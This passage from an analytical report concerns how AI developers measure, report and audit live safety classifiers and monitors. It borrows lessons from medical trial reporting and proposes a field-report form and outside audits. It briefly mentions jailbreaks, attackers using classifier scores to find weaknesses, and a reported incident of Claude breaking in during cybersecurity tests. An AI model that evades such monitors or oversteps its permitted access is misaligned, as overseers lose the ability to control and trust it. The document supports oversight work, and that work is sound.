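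Both studies used constructed changes, and nobody has shown that either method works on gradual changes in a live product. A share of 11.5% is more than 10,000 times the share of misuse in the worked example with 10 million conversations, so misuse there could double or triple without setting off an alarm on the product's total traffic. The developer should run separate alarms for each product and large customer, where one campaign can make up a much bigger share of the traffic. It should also repeat the shadow run's labelling on a fixed schedule, perhaps every three months, and sooner if an alarm goes off while the daily test items still score normally.

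## What to report and who should check it

A developer gets new estimates each time it repeats its labelling. Readers can use these estimates only if they know which classifier, policy and traffic each one describes, and whether the developer has published all its results or only the best ones. Medical researchers faced the same problems of incomplete description and selective publication long ago.

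### Reporting rules in medicine

*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared 74 trials in the files of the US Food and Drug Administration with what journals had published. The agency judged 38 of the trials positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the other 36, 22 were never published and 11 were published as if they had succeeded. As a result, 48 of the 51 published trials (94%) appeared positive, although the agency had judged only 38 of all 74 (51%) positive.

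Trial registration makes selective reporting harder to hide. Medical researchers enter a trial and its main outcome in a public register before they enrol the first patient. In 2005 leading medical journals began to refuse unregistered trials, and a 2007 US law made registration compulsory for many drug and device trials. AI developers have no such register, so a company could run five shadow deployments of slightly different classifiers and publish only the best result, and nobody outside the company would know about the other four.

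STARD, a reporting guideline first published in 2003 and revised in 2015, lists what a study of diagnostic accuracy should report. For a safety classifier, the equivalent study is a benchmark or a labelled shadow run. STARD's 30 items include the test's cut-off and whether the researchers chose it in advance, whether the people reading the test already knew the diagnosis, and how the researchers handled unclear results. They also include the full table of test results against diagnoses, from which readers can recalculate any rate.

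DECIDE-AI (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) is for the first small live studies, in which clinicians start to act on the software's output. It has 17 items specific to AI and 10 general ones. Researchers must report how people used the software, what errors and harms occurred, and any changes they made to it during the study. Changes are normal at that stage, but readers need to know which version produced which result.

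CONSORT-AI (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) adds 14 items to the general checklist for randomised trials. They include the version of the algorithm, how the trial handled missing or poor-quality inputs, and an analysis of the software's mistakes.

### Whether the rules improved reporting

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) provides striking evidence for registration. It covers 55 large trials of treatments for heart disease funded by one US institute. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials reported a significant benefit. Afterwards, when researchers had to declare their main outcome in advance, only 2 of 25 did. Registration may not explain the whole drop, since newer treatments also had to improve on better existing care.

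Someone still has to enforce registration, though. Mathieu, Boutron and colleagues (2009), in *Comparison of Registered and Published Primary Outcomes in Randomized Controlled Trials*, found that researchers had adequately registered only 147 of 323 published trials. In 46 of the 147, the main outcome in the paper differed from the one in the register, a discrepancy that readers could detect by comparing the two.

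Checklists have had a more modest effect. Korevaar, Wang and colleagues (2015), in *Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, counted how many of the 25 items in the original STARD list appeared in papers from leading journals. The average rose from 11.9 in 2000 to 15.3 in 2012, so almost a decade after STARD was introduced, a typical paper still omitted more than a third of the list.

A trial can meet most of the CONSORT-AI checklist and still omit the items that matter most. Plana, Shung and colleagues (2022), in *Randomized Clinical Trials of Machine Learning Interventions in Health Care*, found that none of 41 trials met every item, and that 38 had no analysis of the software's errors. Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues (2024) found that the median trial among 65 complied with 90% of the items, but that researchers often omitted items such as the version of the algorithm. Only 3 of the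 52 journals that published those 65 trials explicitly endorsed or required CONSORT-AI.

A reporting form for classifiers should be short enough that a blank entry is obvious, and someone other than the developer should have the authority to ask about it.

### A one-page field report

Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends asking two questions from graduate-school journal clubs about any safety evaluation: what did the researchers measure, and what claims does that support? The form below, filled in for an imaginary silent run, should let a reader answer both.

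| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | Biological weapons policy 3.1, classifier 2.4, with the guarded model named |
| Threshold | Fixed before the run; flags 0.04% of WildChat |
| Dates | 2 to 29 March 2026 |
| Traffic | 10 million consumer chats. Left out: all API traffic (40% of the company's requests) and chats on which the classifier timed out (1.2% of chats) |
| Unit | Conversation, counting only the first flag in each |
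| Flag rate | 5,000 of 10 million (0.05%) |
| Labelled false-positive rate | 0.043% (95% interval 0.041% to 0.044%), from 400 labelled flags |
| Recall | 90% (86% to 93%) on 300 planted requests, assuming that real misuse resembles them. Reviewers found no misuse in 10,000 random unflagged chats, so recall on real misuse could be as low as about 20% |
| User groups | Verified biologists: 30 false flags in 1,200 harmless chats (2.5%, interval 1.8% to 3.5%) |
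| Red teaming | 40 people, 1,000 hours, on the same version; no universal jailbreak |
| Changes during the run | None. Engineers repaired a template fault on 1 March and restarted the run |
| Labelling | Two employees who could not see the scores; they agreed on 370 of 400 flags and a third settled the rest |

Recall is awkward to report, but a single figure would mislead. Sixty of the 400 labelled flags were correct, which implies about 750 correct flags among all 5,000. Reviewers found no misuse in 10,000 randomly chosen conversations, but the classifier could still have missed up to about 3,000 conversations overall. Recall could then be as low as 750 out of 3,750, or 20%. The 90% figure measures only how well the classifier catches requests written by the company's own staff, so it would be misleading if published alone.

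The threshold entry gives the share of a public dataset that the classifier flags, because readers without access to the classifier can't interpret a raw score such as 0.82. Williams and colleagues set a good example for reporting traffic and dates. They list the sampling window and approximate number of conversations for every release they studied, such as about 700,000 for GPT-5.4 from 12 to 26 March 2026, and state that they date each conversation by its last user message.

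A developer should file the first five rows before the run and number its runs in order. If it publishes run 7 but not run 6, readers can then ask what happened to run 6.

### Five published accounts against the form

Developers have published research papers to explain methods and product announcements to tell customers what has changed. Both are good reasons to publish, and the gaps below do not break any rule.

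| Account | What it supplies | What is missing or incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues, on the final system | Guarded model, dates, flag rate, number of red-team hours and attempts | The final threshold, excluded traffic, labels for the flags, recall on live traffic, results by user group, intervals |
| Anthropic's August 2026 biology update | The change of policy in outline, the guarded and fallback models, the relative fall in biology fallbacks | The main text has no absolute flag rate, test dates, threshold, recall or red-teaming effort |
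| Zhang and colleagues, on self-assessment | Model, recall at a stated false-positive rate, a separate figure for high-priority cases | The headline recall uses another classifier's verdicts as the truth |
| Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) | Scope, kinds of attacker considered, test sets, red-teaming effort, limitations | Flag rate, labelled false-positive rate and recall on live traffic |
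| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra system card | The two-stage design and the sources of the monitor's test cases | The test cases are a deliberately hard mixture, so scores on them can't stand in for live error rates |

Cunningham and colleagues come closest to a field report because they give the dates, the guarded model, and a flag rate from real traffic. Someone at the company could fill several of the gaps in an afternoon. The threshold and the list of excluded products must already exist, and calculating a confidence interval for the flag rate requires only the number of queries. Labeling queries would take longer, but a few hundred labels would be enough to estimate a useful false-positive rate.

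The 2025 safeguards report has a different weakness. Anthropic prepared it for the launch of Claude Opus 4, so it couldn't include results from the model's public use. But Anthropic was unusually frank about which version of the classifiers the evidence concerned. The red-team results came from earlier classifiers, and Anthropic warned that the deployed ones might be less robust because they were smaller and had a lower target for false positives. It also reported both the benefit and the drawback of retraining on variations of known jailbreaks, which cut the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53% but raised false positives on a set of graduate-level biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%.

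Some of the missing live figures may already exist. Anthropic's companion document, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), explains that slower monitoring systems, which check conversations afterwards, let the company identify the rate of false positives and assess how often attacks get past the live classifiers, but it gives neither number. Both would depend on the slower systems' accuracy, but if Anthropic stated the accuracy it assumed, they would fill two of the most important entries on the form.

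### What current guidance asks for

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) recommends ways to design, run and report evaluations, and warns that a safety claim is only as sound as the evaluation behind it. It says the purpose of a safety evaluation is to find out whether the model did the right thing "given a specific input". That suits a benchmark, but a field report also has to establish how often each kind of input arrives.

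The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include the leading AI developers. Its *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* recommends testing the whole system, including its safeguards, before, during and after launch. It also recommends testing under both ordinary use and attack, because each reveals risks that the other misses. It doesn't mention shadow deployment or specify any rate that a company should publish.

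The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for Evaluating Misuse Safeguards of Frontier AI Systems* (2025) sets out five steps in which a developer states what its safeguards must achieve, describes them, collects evidence that they are sufficient, plans how to reassess them after deployment, and justifies its overall conclusion. Field evidence fits most naturally in the fourth step. But the document focuses on whether safeguards reduce misuse enough, so a developer could complete all five steps without reporting how often its safeguards obstruct biologists.

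The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models (2025) is the nearest thing to a legal duty. Signing it is voluntary, but the AI Act requires all providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, and following the code is one way to show that they do. Signatories promise to monitor their models after release, and the code suggests methods such as user feedback, bug bounties and privacy-preserving logging. The code also requires model evaluations to have external validity, which Rothwell found was neglected in medicine. It does not require a shadow run or a labelled false-positive rate.

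Signatories send their full model reports to the EU's AI Office and publish summaries when needed to assess or reduce risk. A regulator could therefore ask for every entry on the form without publishing the sensitive ones. That would probably do more than another voluntary checklist, since few journals required CONSORT-AI.

### Which figures a company can fairly withhold

Companies have reasons for secrecy. In 2025 Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* described giving government red-teamers direct access to classifier scores, which helped them refine their attacks and find weaknesses faster. Criminals could use the scores in the same way. A list of missed cases would help them more, because each one is a working method of evading the classifier.

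This argument applies to only part of the form. Attackers gain little from knowing the dates of a run, how many flags reviewers labelled or how often biologists were blocked. Overall recall is harder to judge. A low figure might encourage people to try, but they wouldn't learn from it how to succeed, whereas they would from recall for each type of disguise. The company could publish the overall estimate and show the breakdown only to an auditor.

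Developers may also withhold figures because they are embarrassing or would help competitors, and outsiders can't tell whether security is the real reason. The traffic has to stay private to protect users. So someone other than the developer has to check the data, and there are several ways to arrange this.

### Auditors with secure access

The most thorough option is to let outside auditors work inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, had begun to receive access like an employee's and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic (2025) had already let METR read all the text redacted from the public version of a pilot report on the risks of misaligned behaviour by Claude Opus 4.

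An auditor whom the company chooses and can dismiss may hesitate to criticise it. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially, which helps, but the company still decides whom to invite. The terms of access matter as much as financial independence. For METR's investigation of Claude's break-ins during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic agreed to provide transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to let employees share confidential information. An auditor of a shadow run should have similar rights, including the right to draw the random sample rather than receive one from the company.

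When Anthropic's biology classifiers were off on its contractor platforms, the same fault had also stopped the logging, The Next Web reported, so even complete access to the logs wouldn't have revealed the problem. An auditor should therefore start by comparing the classifier's log with a list of every place where people can use the model.

The other objection is privacy, since auditors add to the number of people who can read users' conversations. A company can give them summaries instead. In a study using a tool called Anthropic Insights, Anthropic gave outside researchers the tool's outputs and about 60 days to analyse them. It reviewed their drafts for accuracy about the method, but the researchers drew their own conclusions. Sharing only summaries protects users well and would suit a comparison of flag rates between groups, but it doesn't let auditors check labels, because they can't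 decide whether a flag was correct without reading the conversation.

### Forecasts that outsiders can check later

A developer can also commit to a prediction before it sees the results, as OpenAI did with its deployment forecasts. It can keep the prediction private at first by publishing only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file containing the prediction. If anyone altered the file afterwards, its hash would no longer match the published one.

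The company still chooses what to predict and usually measures the outcome too, so a frozen forecast prevents only one kind of cheating. It works best when outsiders can observe the result. For example, in the 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten, which is 37 to 73 days a year. Researchers who monitor public forums could keep their own count, but Anthropic would first have to define "highly effective" precisely enough that both sides would count the same jailbreaks.

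### Public datasets and government tests

Public datasets such as WildChat let different companies run their classifiers on the same conversations, which they can't do with live traffic. Using these datasets also protects the privacy of the companies' own users. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* recommends validating on external and synthetic datasets before deployment so that staff don't have to read production conversations routinely. But it warns against assuming that a detector's probabilities will stay accurate on live traffic.

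Another problem arises if companies use the dataset to set their thresholds. A developer that adjusts its classifier until it flags 0.1% of WildChat will report 0.1%, however good or bad the classifier is. The Frontier Model Forum suggests publishing part of a test set, so that experts can judge its quality, and keeping the rest hidden. Doing the same with this dataset would help, but an independent body would have to hold the hidden part and run the test.

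Governments can test with information that no company would give the public. The US and UK institutes have worked with Anthropic over long periods, with daily contact at critical stages, and Anthropic reports that this work uncovered more complex weaknesses than single evaluations did. But these tests are mostly attack exercises, so they don't measure the false-positive rate, and the findings often stay confidential. A government may also be a customer or an opponent of the company it is testing, as the dispute over Fable 5 showed.

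### A small audit that would be worth having

Secure access is the only one of these options that lets an auditor check the labels on real traffic, and the check need not take long. Suppose an auditor draws 100 of the 400 labelled flags at random, reads them without seeing the company's verdicts and agrees with every one. By the rule of three, the auditor and the company would be unlikely to disagree on more than about 3% of the flags, which would hardly change the false-positive rate in the example. At five minutes a conversation, the work would take a little over eight hours.

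The same check would be much less useful for measuring recall. Nearly all of 100 unflagged conversations would be harmless and easy to label, so agreement on them would mean almost nothing. The auditor should write new harmful requests, send them through the live product from accounts that the company can't identify in advance, and count how many the classifier catches. The company's safety staff would have to agree to this beforehand, and one person outside the classifier team would need the list of accounts to prevent a real investigation. With 100 such requests, the interval around the recall estimate would be wide, but the developer couldn't have trained the classifier on them.
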